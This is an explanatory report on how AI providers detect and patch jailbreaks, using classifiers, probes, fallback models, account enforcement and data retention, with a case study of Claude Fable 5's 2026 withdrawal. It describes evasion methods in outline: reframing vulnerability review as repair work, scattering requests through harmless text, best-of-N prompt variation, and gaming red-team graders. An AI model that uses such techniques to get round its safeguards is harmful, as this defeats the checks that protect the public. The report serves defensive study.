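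When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker fallback model can still give the user an answer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), published the day Fable 5 launched, explained that this limits harm because the fallback, Claude Opus 4.8, did not have the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A fallback also makes false positives less disruptive, so the company can use a wider safety margin. A student whose harmless biology question trips the classifier gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

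The provider can also change the fallback model. At launch, blocked biology questions went to Opus 4.8, and they now go to Opus 5. This presumably gives legitimate users better answers, but it also makes more capable help available to anyone the classifier was right to block. The weaker fallback model has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

These checks cover everything the model reads, including search results and attached files, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Software that uses Claude through the API switches models only if the customer has set this up, but the block applies either way.

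### The layers around GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 is an example of these parts working together. OpenAI gave its three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, somewhat different safeguards to match their abilities. It says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. To reduce the effect on legitimate users, OpenAI lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool.

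The first layer is training the model to refuse harmful requests. For biology, OpenAI trains the model separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to share weaknesses. A classifier adds little as a second layer if every jailbreak that works on the model also works on the classifier.

Sol and Terra also have classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the rest of the answer or resumes sending it. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers for each one.

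All three models have a two-stage scan of the conversation. A fast classifier first checks whether the subject is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a safety monitor sorts answers using a list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. OpenAI can also change the policies behind these safeguards, as it did during the month of private testing before launch.

In OpenAI's tests, the whole scanning system caught 94.8% of harmful biology examples and 80.6% of harmful cybersecurity examples. OpenAI deliberately filled the tests with difficult and borderline cases, so these figures do not show what share of real attacks the system would catch.

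A miss rate of one in five for cybersecurity is less alarming than it sounds, because a serious attack needs many successful turns. If each turn had an independent one-in-five chance of escaping detection, only about one attack in 3,000 would get through five turns. But with a universal jailbreak the turns are not independent, because a trick that gets past the scan once will probably get past it again.

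When a review of an account's conversations finds signs of misuse, OpenAI can monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, or remove its access to the most advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities. In the worst cases, it suspends or bans the account. In biology, OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated help with problems at many steps, so frequent refusals or a ban would slow the attacker even if some answers got through.

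OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. It therefore sometimes prompts a user to apply for trusted access, which lets people do more once OpenAI has checked their identity and work. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme accepts individuals and organisations, and its biology programme accepts organisations. Individual members of the cyber programme must turn on stronger account security or lose access to the most capable cyber models. OpenAI still monitors everyone and forbids the highest-risk requests. Anthropic has similar verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, where organisations can apply to use Mythos, the version of its model with fewer safeguards.

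Trusted access gives verified professionals a way to get help that is blocked for other users. This makes stricter blocking for everyone else easier to justify, but it doesn't fix the jailbreak. A company also has to build its identity checks before it needs them. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it had to suspend access for everyone.

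### Reproducing, mitigating and retesting

OpenAI says it responds to a reported jailbreak by reproducing it, mitigating it and retesting. To reproduce a jailbreak, engineers run it repeatedly on their own system and work out which safeguards it gets past. For example, OpenAI ran its automated jailbreak both with blocking switched off and with it switched on.

Those measurements help the company choose a mitigation. If a jailbreak defeats refusal training but the classifiers stop it, an urgent change may not be necessary. If it gets past every safeguard, the company can start with a quick change, such as lowering the classifiers' threshold for blocking, while it works on a more precise one. How urgently the company should act depends on the jailbreak's severity. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a common system for rating severity, which is open for comment until 21 December, according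 to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

The retest repeats the original measurement on the changed system. When OpenAI retested its automated jailbreak and got 0%, it counted a success only when the attacker completed a whole cybersecurity task, which could involve using software tools hundreds of times. This is a sensible way to measure whether a jailbreak is useful for a serious attack. But a run in which the model gave some forbidden help and then stopped would count as a failure for the attacker, so the model may still have produced harmful output despite the 0% score.

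Testing for variants requires new attacks. OpenAI says it keeps its automated search running after release and has a rapid response team. By launch, it had addressed the specific jailbreaks the UK AI Security Institute had reported, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

### A retrained model four weeks later

Retraining changes the model's own behaviour, so it can affect how the model answers every request. On 6 August 2026, four weeks after the original system card, OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT and kept the July safeguards around them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for this update, lets readers compare the two versions of Sol.

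On cybersecurity prompts drawn from real use, the share of answers that met the safety standard rose from 98.1% to 99.9%, but on artificial prompts it fell from 99.8% to 98.2%. In the most severe biology category, Sol improved from 94.3% to 95.4%, while Luna fell from 94.6% to 93.7%. OpenAI describes the biology results as on par with July. The differences are small, and some may be due to the August tests using the models' lowest reasoning settings.

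Still, the scores show why a developer needs to repeat its older tests after retraining, since an improvement on one set of prompts does not guarantee an improvement on another, even within the same subject. The July release had already shown a similar trade-off in biology. Sol was slightly more likely than GPT-5.5 to give an unsafe answer to the most severe prompts, but it refused far fewer harmless ones.

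OpenAI made the August update mainly to improve ChatGPT and does not say when work on the new versions began, so the four-week gap does not measure how long it takes to repair a jailbreak.

### Why monitoring needs stored conversations

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time cannot detect some attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Several hundred variations in a row are plainly an attack, even if any one of them may look like a clumsy question. A spying or extortion campaign may likewise be split into many small tasks across several accounts. The provider has to keep conversations for a while to connect these prompts or tasks.

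Many business customers had zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it stopped offering these agreements for its most capable models and required 30 days of storage instead, including for customers who used the models through cloud companies. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

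By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations stored under this rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Anthropic said in June that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers" but allowed the company to research and mitigate jailbreaks. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements they had already negotiated. This is a substantial burden for a bank or a law firm. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business that lets another company hold its data has to notify its own customers and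 update contracts, and many businesses restrict who may see certain information.

Anthropic also faced pressure from competitors over its data retention policy. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic listed the policy as a business risk, particularly if rivals offered zero retention, and that OpenAI announced its own version in August. Less than a month later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it has since begun to roll out. Customers still have to keep 30 days of conversations, but they can store them in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems check the data for signs of serious misuse and alert the customer, whose staff investigate. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Mythos and Fable, told Bloomberg that Anthropic would also receive an alert but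 could not access the related data.

This should preserve much of the ability to detect misuse, but it may make jailbreaks harder to fix. Anthropic can learn from an alert that something has happened, but its engineers need the actual prompts to reproduce a jailbreak. The company would have to get them from a customer who may be reluctant or legally unable to share them.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* also says that eligible customers may use Fable 5 and its successors with zero retention until the new system is ready for them. The classifiers still check each of these customers' requests as it arrives, but Anthropic has no stored records to search for an attack spread over several days. OpenAI's monitoring has gaps too. In November 2026 the company said it monitored its models across "most" internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security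 incident*.

Stored conversations also help developers detect stolen accounts. Anthropic says some attempted misuse has involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that this is difficult to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. A thief using a bank's login appears to be the bank, and may have any trusted access the bank has. Suspending the whole account would stop the thief but also cut off the bank's employees.

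### Where central control weakens

Anthropic sells its models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and changes do not always reach all of these services at the same time. It updated Fable 5's biology classifier on its own services on 6 August, and its help page listed the cloud partners' services as "to follow". After its suspension, Fable 5 also returned to Anthropic's own services first.

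In both cases the delay was inconvenient but safe, because the partners' customers had a stricter classifier, or no model at all, for longer. The same delay in fixing a jailbreak would be more serious, because attackers could keep using the jailbreak through any partner still without the fix. Anthropic may be able to send out urgent changes faster than routine ones.

Older versions cause a similar problem, because a repair made by retraining exists only in the new version. In November 2026, Anthropic was still offering Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 alongside Fable 5.2. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August, its Codex and ChatGPT Work products stayed on the July versions of GPT-5.6. Businesses often prefer to keep a version they have tested, because a new one may behave differently in their software. To protect the older versions, the developer has to retrain them too, rely on classifiers, or retire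 them and make customers switch.

Classifiers that read text are easier to share between versions. OpenAI adapted some of its text classifiers from GPT-5.5 for GPT-5.6. The activation classifiers need separate work for each model, so every old version on sale adds to the work of a fix.

A provider has even less control when it lets customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer supplies examples, and the provider trains and runs a private version for them. This training can weaken the model's refusals, even when the customer doesn't intend it, because it alters the weights that refusal training shaped. The provider still holds the private version's weights and can screen the customer's examples, keep running its classifiers on that version, and delete it if necessary. But retraining the original model doesn't change private versions made earlier, and a classifier tuned to the original's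 activations may be less accurate on a fine-tuned version. To know whether a fix works for these customers, the provider would have to test it on their versions too.

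## How a reported jailbreak becomes a fix

A jailbreak report usually contains one or a few prompts. The developer needs a defence that also catches unreported prompts with different wording and subjects, without disrupting ordinary users. One way to build it is to generate thousands of artificial examples from the few real ones, train a safety classifier on them, and test it on attacks that were not in its training data.

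In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) carried out this process and published their code. They doubted that anyone could soon build a system that resists every attack, because attackers had publicly broken a leading defence within hours of its release. They therefore measured how well a system could adapt once its developer had seen a few successful jailbreaks. They protected GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, so their figures describe the systems of 2024, but Anthropic followed similar steps when it updated a classifier in August 2026.

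### One prompt becomes a thousand

Engineers first reproduce the reported jailbreak, since a prompt that no longer produces harmful output is a poor example to train on. Peng and colleagues had no real reports, so they simulated them by applying each of six published jailbreak strategies to a set of 100 harmful requests. One strategy disguised the request as part of another task, one led up to it over several turns, and one put it into code. A language model judged which attempts had succeeded. The researchers then gave each defence a few of the successful attempts, sometimes only one per strategy.

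This set-up assumes that a developer can recognise a harmful answer only after the user has received it. That is realistic if the developer relies on human reviewers or a slow, expensive model to check answers.

The next step is to generate variants. Peng and colleagues gave a language model one successful jailbreak and a different harmful request, then asked it to summarise how the jailbreak worked and write a new one on the same principle. They made 1,000 attempts for each strategy, so a prompt about one crime led to examples about many others.

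Each example also needs a label. Peng and colleagues labelled the variants as harmful and took their harmless examples from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Automatic labels can be wrong. One variant was meant to ask for a bomb but instead asked for a household device to warn the neighbours of an emergency. They report many failures like this, and the size of their training sets suggests that they left most of these variants in. A classifier trained on enough of them would learn to block harmless requests.

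Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, published two months later, is stricter about this. It recommends checking that every generated attack gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model, and warns that training on poor attacks may make a classifier worse.

### Five defences from the same examples

Peng and colleagues used the examples to build five defences. The simplest blocked any prompt that matched one of a set of text patterns written by a language model. Another converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then learned to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using those numbers. A third showed an existing classifier the five most similar known jailbreaks each time it judged a new prompt. A fourth added a short safety reminder to the end of suspicious prompts.

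For the remaining defence, fine-tuning, the researchers further trained Llama Guard 2, an open-weight classifier from Meta, on equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, about 5,000 or 6,000 of each depending on the model they were protecting. Training a separate classifier leaves the chatbot's own weights, and so its other behaviour, unchanged. Anthropic had another reason to prefer classifiers: in its early experiments, training the chatbot itself on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code.

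### Choosing the threshold

A trained classifier gives each request a score, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the system blocks, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that it blocks.

Because harmful requests are rare, even a small false positive rate can affect many people. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would catch 990 harmful requests and flag about 100,000 harmless ones.

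| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million | 99,999,000 |

About 99 of every 100 blocked requests are harmless, so a provider cannot treat a block as proof of bad intent. Reviewing every block by hand would require a large staff. Raising the detection rate to 99.9% would stop nine more harmful requests, while halving the false positive rate would let through about 50,000 more harmless ones. Stopping those nine could still matter more if one of them would have helped someone make a weapon.

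The ten attacks that get through may all come from one person with a universal jailbreak. A 99% detection rate measured on a test set applies only to attacks that resemble those in the set.

Developers usually decide how many false positives they can accept and then catch as many attacks as they can within that limit. Peng and colleagues set the threshold of their fine-tuned classifier so that the system refused as often on the training data as it had before the update. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while adding at most half a percentage point to refusals in ordinary multi-turn conversations. They set separate limits for other kinds of prompt.

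### Familiar and unfamiliar variants

The test has to use examples the classifier has not seen. Peng and colleagues ran two versions. In the familiar version, the attacker used the same six strategies to ask for new harmful things. In the unfamiliar version, the attacker also altered the strategy, for instance by disguising the request with a different code or as a different kind of task.

After one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on unfamiliar ones, averaged over the three models. The text patterns adapted to familiar attacks nearly as quickly, but their effect dropped much more on unfamiliar ones, as one would expect from a defence that matches wording.

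Most of the improvement came from the generated variants. When the researchers fine-tuned the classifier on the observed jailbreaks alone, repeated to fill the training set, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both tests. With 1,000 generated variants per strategy, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently.

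Fine-tuning made the classifier refuse only slightly more WildChat conversations. But the harmless examples used for fine-tuning also came from WildChat, which the original classifier had probably never seen. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this familiarity accounts for part of the result, so the classifier might block harmless requests more often on a real service.

The unfamiliar variants were also easier to block than those a determined attacker could produce, because the researchers chose them in advance. A real attacker can keep adjusting a prompt until it gets past the new classifier. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response depends on finding jailbreaks before criminals exploit them, and that it suits some dangers better than others. The developer has time to react if misuse takes a long series of exchanges, but a fix comes too late if a single answer can cause great harm.

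Before releasing a classifier, a developer can run it in "shadow" mode, where it scores live requests without blocking any. Anthropic did this for a month with the classifiers it described in January 2026, to learn how many requests they would block.

### Starting from written rules

Rapid response needs at least one successful attack to learn from. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how to train a classifier from a written description of what to block, which a developer can do before anyone has reported a jailbreak. The paper treats rapid response as a complement to this method, for weaknesses that turn up later.

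The description, called a constitution, is a set of plain-language lists. Under the one for chemical weapons, the classifier should block help with acquiring, producing or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. It should allow topics such as school chemistry, household cleaning products, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. It should also ignore some other harmful requests, such as forging an identity card or writing a computer virus, presumably because other safeguards deal with them. Anthropic's researchers found the harmless list essential for limiting false positives, because without it a classifier tends to treat the whole subject as harmful.

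A language model without refusal training then writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Software makes more examples by translating and rephrasing these and applying known jailbreak techniques, often several at once. Another automated process generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers also add a lot of harmless text from outside contractors.

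If a reported jailbreak got past the classifier because of the request's form, engineers can add the technique to the transformations and regenerate the data. If the classifier applied the wrong standard of harm, they can edit the constitution. Neither change requires collecting thousands of real attacks by hand.

The 2025 design used the data to train its input and output classifiers. The input classifier's training data included attempts to set up a private code with the model, because the output classifier might not be able to decode an answer written in that code.

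After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses the threshold. Stopping is irreversible, so an answer is completed only if its highest estimate stays below the threshold. Training therefore uses (1 − w)p + wm, where p is the current estimate and m is the highest so far. The weight w starts at 0, which keeps early training stable, and rises to 1 by the time training is three-quarters complete.

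Stopping an answer helps only if it happens before the harmful part. In an automated test, about 1.2% of roughly 10,000 attack attempts produced harmful information before the output classifier stopped the answer.

### Two systems in one paper

The best-known results from *Constitutional Classifiers* concern two different systems, and it is easy to credit one system with the strengths of both.

Anthropic invited 405 outside red-teamers to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Their task was to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with a single jailbreak. From usage logs, the researchers estimate that the red-teamers spent between roughly 3,200 and 7,400 hours on this. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. The best report contained fully detailed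 answers to five.

The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, which made it unusable as a product. The red-teamers also found weaknesses outside the classifiers. In many of the most successful reports, they exploited the automated grading, either by getting very long answers that earned marks for general information or by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless. One apparent universal jailbreak worked because a software bug let the system keep sending text for a while after the classifier had flagged it.

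The classifiers clearly added protection beyond the model's own refusals. On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, a model without refusal training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time. This figure was low because so many of the prompts had lost their harmful meaning. Refusal training reduced it to about 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

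The researchers also estimated how much partial answers would help a criminal with a 50-step process where every step must work. They assumed each step had a 95% chance of success with fully detailed help and a 50% chance with half-detailed help. Their most successful red-teamer's results suggested full help on 60% of the steps and half-detailed help on the rest, for an average chance of success of 77% per step. The chance of completing all 50 steps is then about two in a million, compared with about 8% with an unprotected model. They offer this only as an illustration. A real person could repeat a failed step or ask the model what went wrong.

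The later, practical system used smaller classifiers, a longer harmless list and new thresholds, and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. No red-teamers attacked this version. It refused an extra 0.38% of Claude.ai conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When the researchers applied the improved methods to the prototype's broader rules, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, so the 0.38% is partly due to the narrower subject.

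### The January 2026 successor

Further testing showed that attackers could get past the 2025 design by scattering a forbidden request through harmless material, or by having the model disguise its answer. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggested that attackers could find versions that reduced the model's capability even less.

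The exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request, made these attacks harder but needed more compute. To reduce the compute, Cunningham and colleagues first put a less demanding classifier in front of it, and later replaced that classifier with a "probe", the detector that uses calculations the main model is already doing.

The probe is a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model, so it takes almost no computation. Training it was difficult because each label covered a whole exchange, and many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. The researchers therefore gave more weight in training to the places where the probe's harm score was highest, so that it could still give a harmless opening a low score. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens to stop a single odd word from triggering it.

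In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier. For those exchanges, the system combined the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. This worked better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak is counted as serious here if it got the system to answer at least six of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

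| System | Compute used by the safeguards (previous generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in compute. If the previous generation added roughly the 23.7% to compute reported in 2025, the final system would add less than 1%, though the two papers measured different classifiers. The fall in refusals is smaller than the often-quoted drop from 0.38% to 0.05%, because the previous generation in this comparison refused only 0.073%. Two of the other systems refused less than the final one.

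Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak is based on the fact that none got the system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. They did find one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours. It got answers to at least six of the eight questions, so it would arguably count as universal under the definition elsewhere in the paper, which requires only a majority.

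One success is also too few to measure an improvement precisely. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers had changed the questions and payments between rounds, too. The result suggests that the final system is harder to jailbreak than the previous generation, but can't show that it is harder than the two systems in between.

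Some attackers were more capable than the bounty participants. Experts outside the programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, which no participant had done.

### A patch of a few megabytes

Constitutional Classifiers run on the provider's computers. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fix that a company could send to customers who run a model themselves. The patch is a block of learned numbers, equivalent in length to 50 tokens, that is placed before every prompt. It does not change the model's weights. For Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, the patch is less than 5 megabytes, while the model is about 13 gigabytes.

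To train a patch, the developer first collects answers from a safer model. The developer then adjusts the patch until the flawed model imitates those answers, and trains it further to make the model more likely to give them than its own original answers. The safer model can come from another company, because the method needs only its text. One such patch took under two hours of computing on a single graphics processor, which would make this a fast response to a new jailbreak report.

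Arif and colleagues tested the idea on three small open-weight models that they had first trained to be overly compliant. Before the patch, the models gave unsafe answers to 68% to 70% of the 320 harmful requests in a standard test set. With the patch, they gave no unsafe answers. With a written instruction to refuse harmful requests instead, 28% to 57% of their answers were unsafe.

A model with no failures on a fixed list of 320 requests could still have a true failure rate of nearly 1% on requests of the same kind. Attackers can also ask for things that aren't on the list, or word their requests differently. Arif and colleagues separately tested attacks that adapt to the model's answers, and the patched models resisted them about as well as the safer models they imitated. The researchers still regard stronger adaptive attacks as an open question.

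The test of 320 harmful requests also measured fluency, which does not show how often a patched model refuses harmless questions. A patch that made the model refuse everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests. The Constitutional Classifiers papers are more informative on this point because they report how often real traffic was refused, along with the attack results.

Combining patches caused regressions. With a patch against toxic language, Llama 2 7B produced at least one toxic answer to 43% of a set of provocative prompts, down from 100%. When the researchers trained the same patch further to reduce gender bias, the figure rose to 58%, even though they included examples from the earlier training. Averaging two separate patches brought it back to 100%.

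### The safety margin and the August 2026 biology update

A jailbreak often works by making a harmful request look more innocent, so a wider safety margin forces an attacker to disguise the request more thoroughly. But it also means refusing innocent people whose requests fall within the margin, and in a popular subject there can be many of them.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, because it had judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

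In biology, a malicious request can be hard to tell from an ordinary research question because good and bad projects can involve the same work. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic components of snake venom.

A developer can reduce false positives by moving the threshold, but the classifier will then let through more harmful requests. A better option is to retrain the classifier to separate harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately. Anthropic reports that it did this. It rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result. A developer would take the same steps to block a new jailbreak, but Anthropic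 used them here to make the classifier block less, after making its cybersecurity classifier block more in June.

In Anthropic's own tests, the August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. This should mostly help doctors, nurses, and people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork.

The 85% figure does not give the detection rate or the false positive rate, which depends on how many harmless biology questions people ask. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful requests and for research that could be used for good or harm, but it did not publish how often.

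After the update, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable model. Anthropic blocked these subjects on purpose because it considers them to have both good and dangerous uses, so a more accurate classifier would not have let them through. The company acknowledged that the restriction left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

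## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. In those three weeks, a jailbreak went through a complete patch cycle of discovery, report, reproduction, fix and retest. Developers usually repair jailbreaks in private, but much of this repair became public because the US government intervened. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and whether the company had refused to fix it.

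### From release to suspension

Fable 5 shares its weights with a second model, Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to the partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that under 5% of sessions had any fallback to Claude Opus 4.8.

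Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had obtained restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, and Amazon declined to discuss the matter. On 15 June, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Under coordinated disclosure, Amazon would have reported the finding to Anthropic first.

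On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. Fortune (2026) later reported that this followed a phone call between Jassy and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline before imposing export controls. The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

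The US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in public use. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been relying on Fable 5. When a provider controls a hosted model centrally, any government with authority over that provider can control the model too.

### What the researchers obtained

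The most detailed outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, who said she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read the researchers' paper. According to her summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly listed vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems, but it produced patches when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the patches, which took several manual steps.

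On 30 June Anthropic gave a similar account but added that the technique had led Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Moussouris and Anthropic may be describing the same script, since one way to test a security patch is to run the attack and see whether it still works.

In early July, Anthropic published the four categories of request that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish.

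| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test it, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
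| Benign use | Repairing simple or known flaws, debugging, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false positives |

Most of what the researchers obtained falls into the two lower-risk categories, since repairing known flaws is benign and finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify as lower-risk, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic nevertheless described the whole finding as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". That description may be fair for a demonstration involving one simple, known flaw, but it does not clearly follow from Anthropic's list.

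### The demand for a fix

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest public version of the administration's case in a post on X on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Sacks said the administration then imposed the controls reluctantly and would be glad to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. He called the administration's demand "a reasonable safety request" and said the refusal was at odds with Anthropic's reputation for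 caring about safety, in a passage that Reece (2026) copied to his blog.

Sacks said he believed all this to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand. Senior officials anonymously told Politico something similar. They said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them, and that Bessent had told Amodei directly that he was making a bad decision.

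A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. That account and the hours of phone calls could both be true if the officials talked about a jailbreak and brought up national security only at the end. Politico also reported that Amodei argued during the calls that the bypass was narrow.

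It seems clear that Amodei did not want to withdraw Fable 5, but less clear whether he refused to fix it. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic argued against recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak, and warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It did not mention a request to fix the model. The classifier that eventually blocked the technique took up to 18 days, so a 90-minute deadline to "fix or withdraw" was in practice a demand to withdraw, unless a cruder change would have satisfied the government. Anthropic might have been able to lower a blocking threshold within hours, but this would have caused many more false positives. Neither side has said whether they discussed this option.

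Two other explanations for the order circulated at the time. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access, but it did not know what evidence they had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised the subject when discussing the jailbreak with the company. If somebody had obtained Mythos 5, repairing Fable's classifier would not have helped, because Mythos has those safeguards lifted. Others suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had served briefly in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security.

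### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave nobody anything new. In its tests, many less capable models could also identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Moussouris reached a similar conclusion from the paper and said the finding "should never have triggered an export control".

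Sacks replied that Anthropic had itself argued for regulating Mythos as a cyberweapon, so a jailbreak that let people use the weapon had to be serious. His conclusion follows if the technique unlocked Mythos's most dangerous abilities, but Anthropic denied that it did.

The comparison with weaker models supports Anthropic's position on the outputs in the report, but it is less informative about the technique. The researchers used code with publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, which many models could find. Tests on easy flaws cannot show what Fable 5 would do if someone used the same technique on difficult code, where its advantage over other models would matter. The classifiers might have blocked such a request, or they might have treated it as another repair job. Finding out would require testing the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, and neither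 side's public account includes such a test.

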